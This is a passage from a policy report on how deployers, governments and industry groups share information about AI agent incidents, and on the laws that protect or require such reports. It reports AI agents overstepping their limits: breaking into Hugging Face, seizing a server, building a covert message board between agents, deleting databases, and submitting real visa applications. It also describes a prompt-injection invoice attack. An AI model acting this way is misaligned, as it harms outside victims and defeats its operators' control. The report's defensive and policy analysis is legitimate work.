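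The retailer could improve its chances by sending two messages. The first, marked green, would describe the attack and the risky combination of permissions without naming the victim, and other industries' ISACs could pass it on. The second would contain the details that might identify the retailer and would stay within the group.

### Government channels in the United States

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also takes reports about AI incidents. In January 2025 it released a playbook (CISA, 2025) that explains how companies can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, what protections apply and what the agency will do with a report. The playbook is mainly for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's programme for planning defences with technology companies and other partners.

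Unlike an ISAC, CISA can compare reports from every industry and warn all of them, so a deployer that uses the playbook doesn't need to know which other industries use its connector. But sharing under the playbook is voluntary and has no deadline for companies, and firms outside the programme are less likely to know that the playbook exists.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a more specialised body, an AI-ISAC, to share information about threats to AI security across critical infrastructure industries such as energy, banking and health care. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the job jointly to the White House's cyber director, the Department of Homeland Security and an AI standards centre in the Commerce Department. An AI-ISAC could span industries, as agent incidents do.

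Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described work on the AI information-sharing centre as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. The centre does not appear to have opened since.

The government's attention has meanwhile moved to a White House task force on AI, in which CISA has no visible role. Geller pointed this out in early October in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). CISA was still missing a month later, and experts quoted in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) warned that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. That seems likely, because CISA already has the contacts and procedures needed for such work.

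On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Such a scheme might not help a deployer whose own agent fails, because it would cover attacks in which the criminal uses AI, whether or not the victim does. In the invoice attack, the thief needed only a word processor, and the agent was the retailer's own.

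*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report recommending that the government designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. This would expand CISA's role and give the industry access to more federal services. The proposal focuses on protecting models and data centres, so deployers would benefit mostly from having safer suppliers.

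Companies also want to speak freely when officials are present. The Department of Homeland Security has set up a council, ANCHOR-CI, to replace an earlier forum where infrastructure companies and the government discussed threats. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the new charter omits the old one's liability protections. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said that industry leaders had relied on those protections for candid discussions. Health-ISAC represents companies that would gain from more protection, but its complaint matches the main criticism of SAFE.

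### MITRE, suppliers and public databases

MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATLAS catalogue of attacks, has run a sharing scheme for AI incidents since October 2024. Any organisation can submit an incident through a web form. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the report with a group of trusted contributors. Deployers have worked with MITRE on the wider project from early on, including banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup.

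This channel resembles SAFE more than any other already operating. It is open to every industry, accepts reports specifically about AI and hides the sender's name. However, it sets no deadlines, and a small firm that submits one incident may not be admitted to the group that receives the others. There are no public figures on how many reports arrive or how quickly they go out, so a deployer can't easily tell whether writing one is worth the effort.

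The retailer should also report the invoice to the makers of the model, the harness and the connector. These suppliers can sometimes fix the flaw for everyone. When the cause is a shared connector, its supplier's customer list is the best available list of firms to warn. Irregular's customers learned about their test environments this way.

Suppliers don't always warn every customer at risk. After the Drift theft, Salesloft's first warning covered only some of them. Suppliers also have commercial reasons to play down a problem.

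A report to one supplier may not reach others whose products have the same flaw. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that outside researchers often tell only one developer about a flaw that affects many. They propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone it concerns. The FLARE-AI form is a step towards this, although it still sends reports to few organisations. The centre would mainly serve researchers, but it would be just as useful to a deployer that didn't know whether its model, harness or connector was at fault.

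Anyone can use public incident databases. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, where volunteers and editors collect cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news reports. Both are useful for research and for persuading a manager that a risk is real. A security team would get little from them during an attack, because most entries appear only after journalists have written about the case and few describe permissions or traces. A deployer that wants to stay anonymous has no reason to submit its incidents to a database that names companies.

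The OECD has also written a common framework for incident reports, which two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO, are considering as a basis for their own work. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI site, warns that the framework lacks information security teams need, which could discourage them from using it. The post separates accidents from security incidents, which it defines as intentional acts by an attacker. That distinction works for the doctored invoice but not for the break-in at Hugging Face, where an AI system attacked a company that nobody had told it to attack. A standard based on the two categories would need a way to classify such cases.

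### Which deployers have nowhere to go?

The table compares the channels. "Protection" means anything that limits the harm to a firm that shares. For sharing with ISACs and CISA, this includes the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, where it applies.

| Channel | Who may join | What they share | How fast | Protection | Operating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Organisations of any kind, including deployers | Agent incidents, some near misses and the evidence | At once to those affected, four business days to SAFE | Confidential first report, no safe harbour | No, still a draft in September 2026 |
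| Frontier Model Forum | Large developers | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | No public deadline | An agreement that restricts use | Yes |
| Industry ISACs | Firms in the industry, usually for a fee | Mostly indicators and attack methods | Often within hours | Anonymous posting, sharing labels, the 2015 Act | Yes |
| CISA's AI playbook | Mainly partners in CISA's programme | AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Voluntary, no deadline | Sharing labels, the 2015 Act | Yes |
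| AI-ISAC | Probably critical infrastructure firms | Threats to AI security | Undecided | Undecided | No |
| MITRE's incident sharing | Anyone can submit, trusted contributors receive | AI incidents without names | No deadline | Removal of identifying details | Yes |
| Suppliers | Their customers | Flaws in the supplier's product | Up to the supplier | The contract | Yes |
| Public databases | Anyone | Mostly incidents already in the news | After publication | Little | Yes |

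A large bank belongs to an ISAC, probably has contacts at CISA, and can join MITRE's group or the Open Secure AI Alliance. It also has staff who can read a warning and test an agent against it. A small retailer with a purchasing agent and no security team has almost none of this. It could pay to join an ISAC, but nobody on its staff could use the technical alerts. Its best hope is that its agent's supplier belongs to these groups and acts on their warnings.

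Existing channels also serve deployers poorly, whatever their size, when an agent fails without an attacker. If an agent deletes its own company's database, the ISACs have no attacker to warn about, and SAFE's three kinds of incident don't clearly cover the case. MITRE's scheme might accept the report. The firm can tell the developer, but other deployers whose agents have the same permissions will hear about the failure only if the developer decides to tell them.

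Some firms in different industries share a component without knowing it. Sometimes the supplier can reach all of them, as Salesloft eventually could. But if the component is an openly published model, nobody has a full list of the firms running it. A retailer that found a serious flaw in its downloaded copy of Qwen3 VL could tell Alibaba, but Alibaba can't repair the copies on other firms' machines. To reach the other users, the retailer would have to publish a warning, which attackers would also read.

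## What does the law protect, and what must be reported?

Whichever channel the retailer uses, its warning will be a written account of what went wrong, which someone may later use against the retailer. Some laws reduce this risk for firms that share voluntarily, and others require firms to report certain incidents. Legislators wrote most of these laws with ordinary cyberattacks in mind, so the laws cover some agent incidents well and others hardly at all.

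### The legal risks of sharing

The supplier that never received its £40,000 might sue the retailer. In an American court, it could demand any relevant documents, including the agent's trace and the write-up that the retailer sent to other firms. A firm that expects a lawsuit also has to stop deleting such records. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a candid report may set out what failed, what engineers knew and when the company found out. A plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use all of that. The retailer's list of root causes shows what it could have done differently, which helps other firms but would also help the supplier's lawyer.

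Firms often ask their lawyers to commission the investigation, because legal privilege and related rules can let a firm withhold documents prepared for a lawsuit from the other side. The firm can lose that protection if it shares the documents. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a consultant's report on its 2019 data breach. The court found that the bank would have wanted much the same report without a lawsuit, and noted that it had given copies to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. Privilege doesn't cover the facts of an incident, so the retailer can reduce this risk by writing a factual warning for other firms and a separate legal analysis that stays with its lawyers.

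Antitrust law is a smaller worry. Regulators are suspicious of competitors who exchange information because those competitors may be coordinating prices. But a warning about a doctored invoice contains nothing about prices, and the US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. Retailers would run more risk if they then agreed not to buy from a particular agent supplier, since that could look like a boycott.

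Privacy law limits what the retailer can include. Its trace contains names and email addresses, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows firms to use personal data to protect their networks only as far as necessary. Fines for the most serious violations can reach 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. If the incident exposed personal data, a privacy regulator could also penalise the firm for the weak security its report describes.

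### What the 2015 Act protects

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these risks for two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify such things as a method of attack, a security vulnerability, the harm an incident caused, or a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker past a security control. This is much broader than the technical signs that security staff usually call indicators. A "defensive measure" is an action, device, procedure or technique that detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability, as long as it doesn't damage other people's systems.

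The table applies these definitions to the kinds of knowledge that a deployer might share.

| What the firm shares | Does the Act cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden sentence and the sender's address | Yes | They identify a method of attack |
| The agent's permission to change bank details without a check | Probably | A vulnerability can lie in a process or procedure as well as in software |
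| The rule that staff must telephone the supplier | Yes | It is a procedure that prevents the attack |
| A harmless test invoice | Probably | It helps other firms detect the vulnerability |
| The complete trace | Only in part | Much of it isn't needed to describe the threat |

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) describes the protections. Nobody can successfully sue a firm for sharing this information in the way the Act allows. Competitors can exchange it without breaking antitrust law. Federal and state disclosure laws, which let the public request government records, don't apply to it. In return, the firm must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat.

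These protections cover sharing, but the firm remains liable for the incident itself. If the supplier sues over its missing payment, the Act gives the retailer no defence, and a court can still order the retailer to produce the original trace. Sharing with the federal government doesn't waive legal privilege, but the Act has no such provision for sharing between companies. The Act also leaves existing confidentiality agreements with suppliers in force.

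### When no outsider attacked

The Act defines a threat as an action that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. The definition doesn't require a human attacker. OpenAI's agents made such an effort when they broke into Hugging Face, so both companies could have used the Act to share what they knew.

The coding agents that tried to delete database tables are a harder case. Each agent had permission to run the command and was working for the developer who had started it, so it is doubtful that the effort was unauthorised. The firm could describe the missing approval step as a security vulnerability, and the Act treats information about a vulnerability as an indicator even if nobody has exploited it. But the Act defines a vulnerability as something that could help defeat a security control, and here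 the developers had switched the control off, so a cautious lawyer might not rely on this argument.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, thinks the existing definitions could cover "a lot of what we need for AI". Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he still wants Congress to add new ones, for example for distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. For deployers, a definition covering harmful actions that an agent takes within its permissions would be more useful, because sharing information about those incidents has the weakest protection.

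### A law that keeps expiring

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years. Since it expired, Congress has renewed it only for short periods, in government funding bills.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expires, and the lapse lasts six weeks |
| November 2025 | Congress extends it to 30 January 2026 |
| End of January 2026 | It lapses again for a few days |
| Early February 2026 | Congress extends it to the end of September |
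| September 2026 | Congress extends it to 11 December |
| 8 December 2026 | House leaders introduce a bill that would extend it again |

The September extension came in a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). According to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026), the December bill has support from both parties and would fund the government until 19 March 2027. As of 8 December, neither chamber had passed it, and the Act was due to expire three days later. A lapse would affect new warnings but wouldn't expose firms for what they had already shared, because the Act continues to protect actions taken before it expires.

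On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the information sharing law for ten years through the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). They argued that AI systems can now find and exploit flaws so fast that defenders have to share information quickly, and that firms hesitate to share when they don't know whether the law will protect them. The House version of the bill contains the ten-year renewal, but the Senate version doesn't.

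*The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the national security think tank CNAS, goes further and recommends making the Act permanent. It reports that sharing slowed during the 2025 lapse but didn't collapse. Health-ISAC's security chief saw companies become less willing to tell the government about threats, and a software industry group said its members were consulting lawyers more often before sharing. This is evidence that the protections matter, but it comes from people who want the Act renewed, and nobody seems to have counted the warnings that firms held back. Daniel also wants renewal, but told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change". He suspects that the uncertainty has mainly discouraged new organisations from starting to share. If so, the lapses matter more for agents than for ordinary software, because most firms that deploy agents have yet to start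 sharing.

The best argument for an expiry date is that it makes Congress review a law that shields companies from lawsuits and lets them pass information to the government. CNAS accepts that such powers need regular review, but argues that the deadline has produced no reform in ten years and that Congress can hold hearings or amend the Act at any time. Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal, which would give Congress time to write definitions for AI. That seems better than extending the Act for another few months, though the threat of expiry has so far done little to bring about updates.

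The main obstacle to a long renewal is a separate dispute over past conduct by the cybersecurity agency CISA, which shares its initials with the Act. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked any long renewal that doesn't also forbid the government to press social media companies to remove posts. Matishak reports that Democrats will take over the committee in 2027, so the deadlock may end then.

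### Duties on developers

Sharing under the 2015 Act is voluntary, but reporting laws are binding. The first four rows of the table apply to developers, and the others can apply to deployers.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
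| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, largest models | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers and deployers of listed systems | At once for deployers, at most 15 days for suppliers | Starts in December 2027 or later |
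| EU's DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | First notice within 24 hours | In force since January 2025 |
| EU's NIS2 | Mostly medium and large firms in listed sectors | Early warning within 24 hours | In force through national laws |
| US CIRCIA | Firms in critical infrastructure | 72 hours | Waiting for the final rules |

The state laws set a high bar for what must be reported. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe. A model that deceives its developer to escape control also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, and that none of the known cases of models breaking out has clearly met it.

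The reports would also do little to warn deployers. California's reports go to the state's emergency services office, which will publish an anonymised summary once a year from 2027. A retailer might read about a flaw many months after the developer reported it, and without the details needed to check its own agent.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission has said that serious cybersecurity breaches count too, though Fischer and Presta note that this guidance isn't binding. A voluntary code of practice gives these developers five days to report such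 a breach.

### Duties on deployers

The EU AI Act also regulates deployers, but only those that use "high-risk" systems. These include AI for screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident has to tell the system's supplier immediately, and then the authorities. It also has to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them. It could search those logs for past incidents when another firm sends a warning.

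These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only handles invoices isn't on the high-risk list, so the rules wouldn't apply to the retailer even then.

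Two EU cybersecurity laws affect deployers now. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report major computer incidents within four hours of classifying them as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of them. They must file a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within about a month. NIS2, a directive on network security, requires a similar sequence of reports from firms in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services.

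An event can count as an incident under NIS2 or DORA even if no attacker caused it. NIS2 covers events that compromise data or services, and DORA covers unplanned events that do so. A bank whose agent deleted customer records by mistake might therefore have to report the deletion, but an American bank would struggle to show that the 2015 Act protected a warning about the same mistake.

Both laws also encourage voluntary sharing. DORA allows financial firms to exchange threat information within trusted groups, including attack methods and tools for configuring defences. Firms must follow confidentiality, data protection and competition rules, and tell their regulator when they join a group. NIS2 goes further by explicitly including near misses and letting firms outside the listed sectors report to the authorities voluntarily. A voluntary report can't create additional obligations for the firm,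 and notifying an authority can't in itself increase the firm's liability. But a regulator can still penalise the firm for the weakness behind an incident, so this is less protection than the 2015 Act gives for sharing itself.

In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will give covered firms 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The duty starts only when CISA finishes the rules. In late September, Poireault (2026) wrote in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* that the Act was expected to move forward soon but key details were still uncertain.

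CIRCIA could cover some of the shared failures that matter most to deployers. It lists unauthorised access through a compromised supplier as a type of substantial incident, which describes both the Drift theft and the LiteLLM attack. It also provides legal protection that SAFE can't offer. A court can't admit as evidence a CIRCIA report or a document that the firm created only to prepare one, and regulators can't punish the firm using information they obtained solely through such a report. Courts and regulators can still use the firm's original logs.

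Firms probably wouldn't have to report the invoice attack under any of these laws. One firm's loss of £40,000 is well below the €100,000 that DORA's rules count as a significant economic impact, and for most larger firms it wouldn't be a severe loss under NIS2. If the same attack hit 50 firms, they would lose £2 million in total, but each would measure only its own loss and conclude that it had nothing to report. Thresholds based on the damage to one firm are therefore bad at detecting correlated failures. An authority could count similar small incidents across firms, but only if firms reported them voluntarily.

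### Hugging Face under these laws

California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face didn't meet the state's reporting threshold. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The Commission could not fine developers of these models until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the intrusion.

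A lower threshold with the same deadlines would have made little difference to Hugging Face. OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion on 20 July and announced it the next day, well within every deadline in the table. The missed opportunities came earlier, such as on 5 July, when OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. If a law had required a report within 72 hours, an authority would have heard by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. It seems unlikely that the authority would have understood the report and acted on it in time. But OpenAI might have investigated more thoroughly before restarting its tests if it had known it would have to explain the event to an outsider.

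GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, uses the case to criticise the existing rules. They don't guarantee that anyone reports such incidents, investigates them independently or passes on the lessons. Even in Europe, where OpenAI sent a report, the law doesn't require an outside investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. GovAI makes seven recommendations:

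- Require reports of near misses.
- Include incidents that happen during training, testing and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses.
- Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it.
- Specify which data developers must preserve.
- Try out safe harbours for firms that report early and candidly.
- Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

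The fourth recommendation would have helped Hugging Face most directly, because a reliable way to trace the agents would have let it contact OpenAI immediately. The last one matters most for deployers, provided that "industry" includes firms that only use the models. GovAI writes mainly about developers, and its proposals would do little about permissions that deployers set themselves.

As with SAFE, the recommendation on near misses needs a limit to keep the number of reports manageable. A law could require reports only when an agent got past at least one control. That rule would have covered the server on 5 July.

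### Federal action in late 2026

Fischer and Presta conclude that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report these break-outs. The White House has so far relied on pressure and voluntary commitments. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House, promising several layers of controls and audits.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The model was supposed to practise on a copy of the form, but the copy didn't load, so it found the real one. Hoefer reports that the White House's new AI task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. A few days later the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a way for developers to report such incidents.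 The task force didn't cite a law that would punish a company for staying silent, but developers may comply anyway because they want government contracts and good relations with the White House.

In November, the task force discussed protecting banks and other critical firms that come forward, as well as national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share security information. According to Constantin, Michael described progress on these standards. The two ideas would suit deployers better if officials combined them, since a bank whose own agent malfunctions needs both a standard for reporting the malfunction and protection when it reports. Under a White House promise, federal agencies could agree not to penalise a firm, but only Congress could stop customers from suing it under state law.

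On 16 October, three federal agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls this the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where developers test models. The table summarises the agencies' document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI.

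| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls, and get staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors work |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly |

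Several of these address what went wrong in the summer. The agencies recommend that agents communicate with each other only through intended channels, which would prohibit the message board that OpenAI's agents made from a package server. The recovery stage is meant to prevent hasty restarts like the one that followed.

The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or safeguards, even if no outsider is harmed. An unauthorised payment could qualify, for example if an agent redirected it for no apparent reason. Actions that result from a prompt injection don't count as uninstructed, because an attacker directed them, so the definition excludes the invoice attack. The practices define near misses separately, and companies can report them to the agencies.

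This fills part of the gap in the 2015 Act, which is better suited to attacks than to unprompted misbehaviour. The agencies say their practices may also apply to deployers of these agents. However, the practices give no new legal protection, so a deployer that reported a control incident would still depend on whether the 2015 Act covered it.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The objection has some merit, since seven of the ten practices concern the developer's own preparation, monitoring, response and recovery, and only one is directly about affected parties. The practices are also voluntary, so they give victims no right to be told. The agencies do recommend that developers create a channel for outsiders to report problems, but this helps only victims who have noticed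 the intrusion and know whose agent was responsible. Neither of the first two companies Anthropic reached in July had noticed anything, and Hugging Face at first didn't know whom to call.

### Do reporting duties discourage sharing?

The Frontier Model Forum warns that firms may tell a sharing group less if sharing information can trigger a duty to report. An ISAC member's lawyers would then want to review even the description of a near miss, so the group would get it later and with less detail.

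The argument is plausible. CNAS describes extra legal checks during the 2025 lapse, which show how a change in legal risk can slow sharing. But the argument comes from an association of developers, the firms that stricter reporting laws would bind, and it applies mainly to badly designed reporting duties. NIS2 addresses the problem by providing that a voluntary report creates no new obligations.

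Voluntary disclosure by developers has a poor record. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, before telling the Australian government by email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A duty to give early notice would have prevented that delay. GovAI adds that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, victims, government testers and the companies' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

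Some delays happen because the company hasn't noticed the incident yet, though. Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about a delay of roughly two months, but Anthropic didn't know about the tip for nearly all of that time. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident wouldn't have shortened that period. Rules about monitoring and keeping logs might have, which is an argument for GovAI's recommendation on preserving data.

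*Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that policymakers should tie reporting rules to the public purposes they serve. For agent incidents, the purpose of warning other firms conflicts with that of helping a regulator decide whether a company was careless. Other firms need a short warning within hours, and they need to know which model, connector and permissions were involved far more than which firm failed. The regulator needs the company's name, its records and a full account of who knew what, and a company that has to meet both needs in one report will write it for the regulator.

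It would therefore make sense to require a brief factual notice when an agent gets past a control and affects someone outside the firm, with a copy to the victim. Firms could then share root causes, near misses and tests voluntarily, with legal protection for what they share. The Congressional Research Service describes CIRCIA and the 2015 Act as working together in roughly this way. But a firm could send the notice and share nothing more, since the 2015 Act makes sharing safer but doesn't reward it.

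## Does sharing reduce harm, and when does it backfire?

Sharing is worthwhile only if the firms that receive warnings suffer less harm. The best test would be to send warnings to a random selection of deployers and compare their losses with those of the other deployers. Nobody appears to have published such a study for AI agents. The available measurements come from ordinary cybersecurity, and most cover the number or timing of warnings rather than losses.

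The closest evidence to a measured reduction in harm comes from mandatory reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that consumers made 10.1 per cent fewer complaints of identity theft when US states required companies to report security breaches to the state's attorney general. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

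The suggested reason is deterrence, meaning that companies take more care when they know they will have to report a breach. If so, a reporting duty could make deployers more careful with their agents even if no other firm read the reports. But a deterrent effect doesn't show that firms learn from each other's incidents.

### A volunteer exchange during the pandemic

The most detailed study of open sharing examines the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which a security specialist founded in March 2020 to collect information about criminals exploiting the pandemic. Anyone could join, and more than 4,000 people and organisations did within about three months. The coalition published a free list of malicious web domains that any firm could block.

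Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (*Helping hands*, 2022) joined the coalition openly as researchers and tracked the list until July 2020. They checked whether other defences had already acted against each domain: the companies that register domains, which can switch them off, and Google Safe Browsing, which makes web browsers warn their users.

| | All listed domains | Domains with a pandemic-related keyword |
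|---|---|---|
| Number listed by 1 July 2020 | 46,832 | 1,229 |
| Other defences acted first | 58.4% | 25.1% |
| Other defences acted later or never | 41.6%, or about 19,500 domains | 74.9%, or about 920 domains |

The list therefore improved most, in proportion, on existing defences against the new pandemic-related abuse that the coalition had formed to fight. Most of the list was ordinary phishing, which existing defences usually caught first. Domains containing "whatsapp" outnumbered those containing any pandemic-related keyword.

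The coalition's own checks were partly responsible. Its software ran each submitted domain through VirusTotal, a service that combines results from many security scanners, and automatically listed only those that at least ten scanners flagged as malicious. This kept mistakes rare, but it also rejected new threats that the scanners didn't yet detect. Only 5 per cent of the domains that members submitted through the coalition's main sharing group reached the list. Before the coalition automated its checks in April, the list was much shorter, and up to 73 per cent of it concerned the pandemic.

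A looser standard can put more legitimate sites on a blocklist. Bouwman and colleagues visited 250 newly listed domains from the coalition's list and 250 from a pandemic blocklist run by the company DomainTools. On the DomainTools list, 6 per cent of the sites had visible pandemic-related abuse, compared with 2 per cent on the coalition's, but 13 per cent were legitimate, compared with 1 per cent on the coalition's.

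The coalition admitted 738 people to that sharing group, but only 47 submitted domains, and ten of those 47 made 90 per cent of the submissions. Activity peaked after a week and a half. Most members had stopped taking part by June, when the coalition introduced a tool that let them check each other's submissions.

The study measured how early the list was, and nobody knows how many thefts the list prevented. Of the 250 domains sampled, 71 per cent were unreachable within four hours of being listed, and only a handful of those came back within a week, so blocking them may have protected few people.

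The result about new threats probably carries over to agents, because attacks on them are also too new for many existing defences to recognise. Checking reports would be harder, though, because an exchange can check a suspicious domain with dozens of scanners, but no similar set of tools can confirm that a combination of permissions is dangerous. Waiting for ten firms to confirm the invoice attack would delay the warning until all ten had noticed it.

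### Threat feeds see little and often arrive late

Many companies subscribe to threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of indicators. If several feeds report the same attackers, a firm needs only one of them. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses over about eight months in 2017 and 2018, and found very little overlap between feeds covering the same type of threat. Even among feeds that list machines scanning the internet for weaknesses, 73 per cent of addresses appeared in only one feed. For malware, spam, botnets and attempts to exploit flaws, the figure was over 97 per cent. Data from 2016 showed the same pattern.

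Each feed may cover a different part of a large problem. Pooling the feeds did help, but the combined list still missed nearly all the scanning addresses that Li and colleagues recorded. They used a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses where almost any visitor is suspicious. In three months it recorded about 20.7 million addresses that appeared to be scanning, and all the scanning feeds together listed 1.7 per cent of them. Coverage was still only around 10 per cent for machines that scanned at least 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day.

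The feeds were also late. Most had a median delay of one to three days after the telescope first detected an address, and one had a median delay of almost nine. In the earlier example of a five-day campaign, a three-day delay would use up most of the available time before anyone had repaired anything.

Paying more doesn't seem to solve this. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) studied two leading commercial suppliers of threat intelligence. Subscriptions in that market cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both suppliers claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, yet only 2.5 to 4 per cent of their indicators for those groups overlapped, depending on the type of indicator. When both reported the same indicator, the later report came about a month after the first on average.

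These results are a strong reason not to depend on indicators, and they probably apply even more strongly to agents, because an attacker can reword a hidden instruction more easily than move to a new internet address. The results are much weaker evidence against sharing root causes. If one warning persuades a retailer to stop its agent from changing bank details, the retailer doesn't need a list of every thief who sends doctored invoices.

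### The US government's automated programme

Since 2016 CISA has run Automated Indicator Sharing, a service that passes indicators between computers in near real time. Participation collapsed even though the service removes many of the usual obstacles to sharing. It is free, the 2015 Act protects what members share, and most of the process is automated.

The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) audits the programme every two years. The Record quotes the 2024 audit, which found that participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that indicators shared fell by 93 per cent. The table uses the longer series in the follow-up audit, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

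| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The two columns don't rise and fall together because a few members supplied most of the indicators. A federal agency that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped sharing in 2022. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one cybersecurity company, which joined that March and supplied more than 80 per cent of the material in each of the two main collections. The 2024 audit also blamed CISA for having no plan to recruit and keep members who would contribute.

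A high count isn't evidence that the service is useful either. An earlier audit, DHS OIG (2022), found limited progress in improving the overall quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, when both columns were rising.

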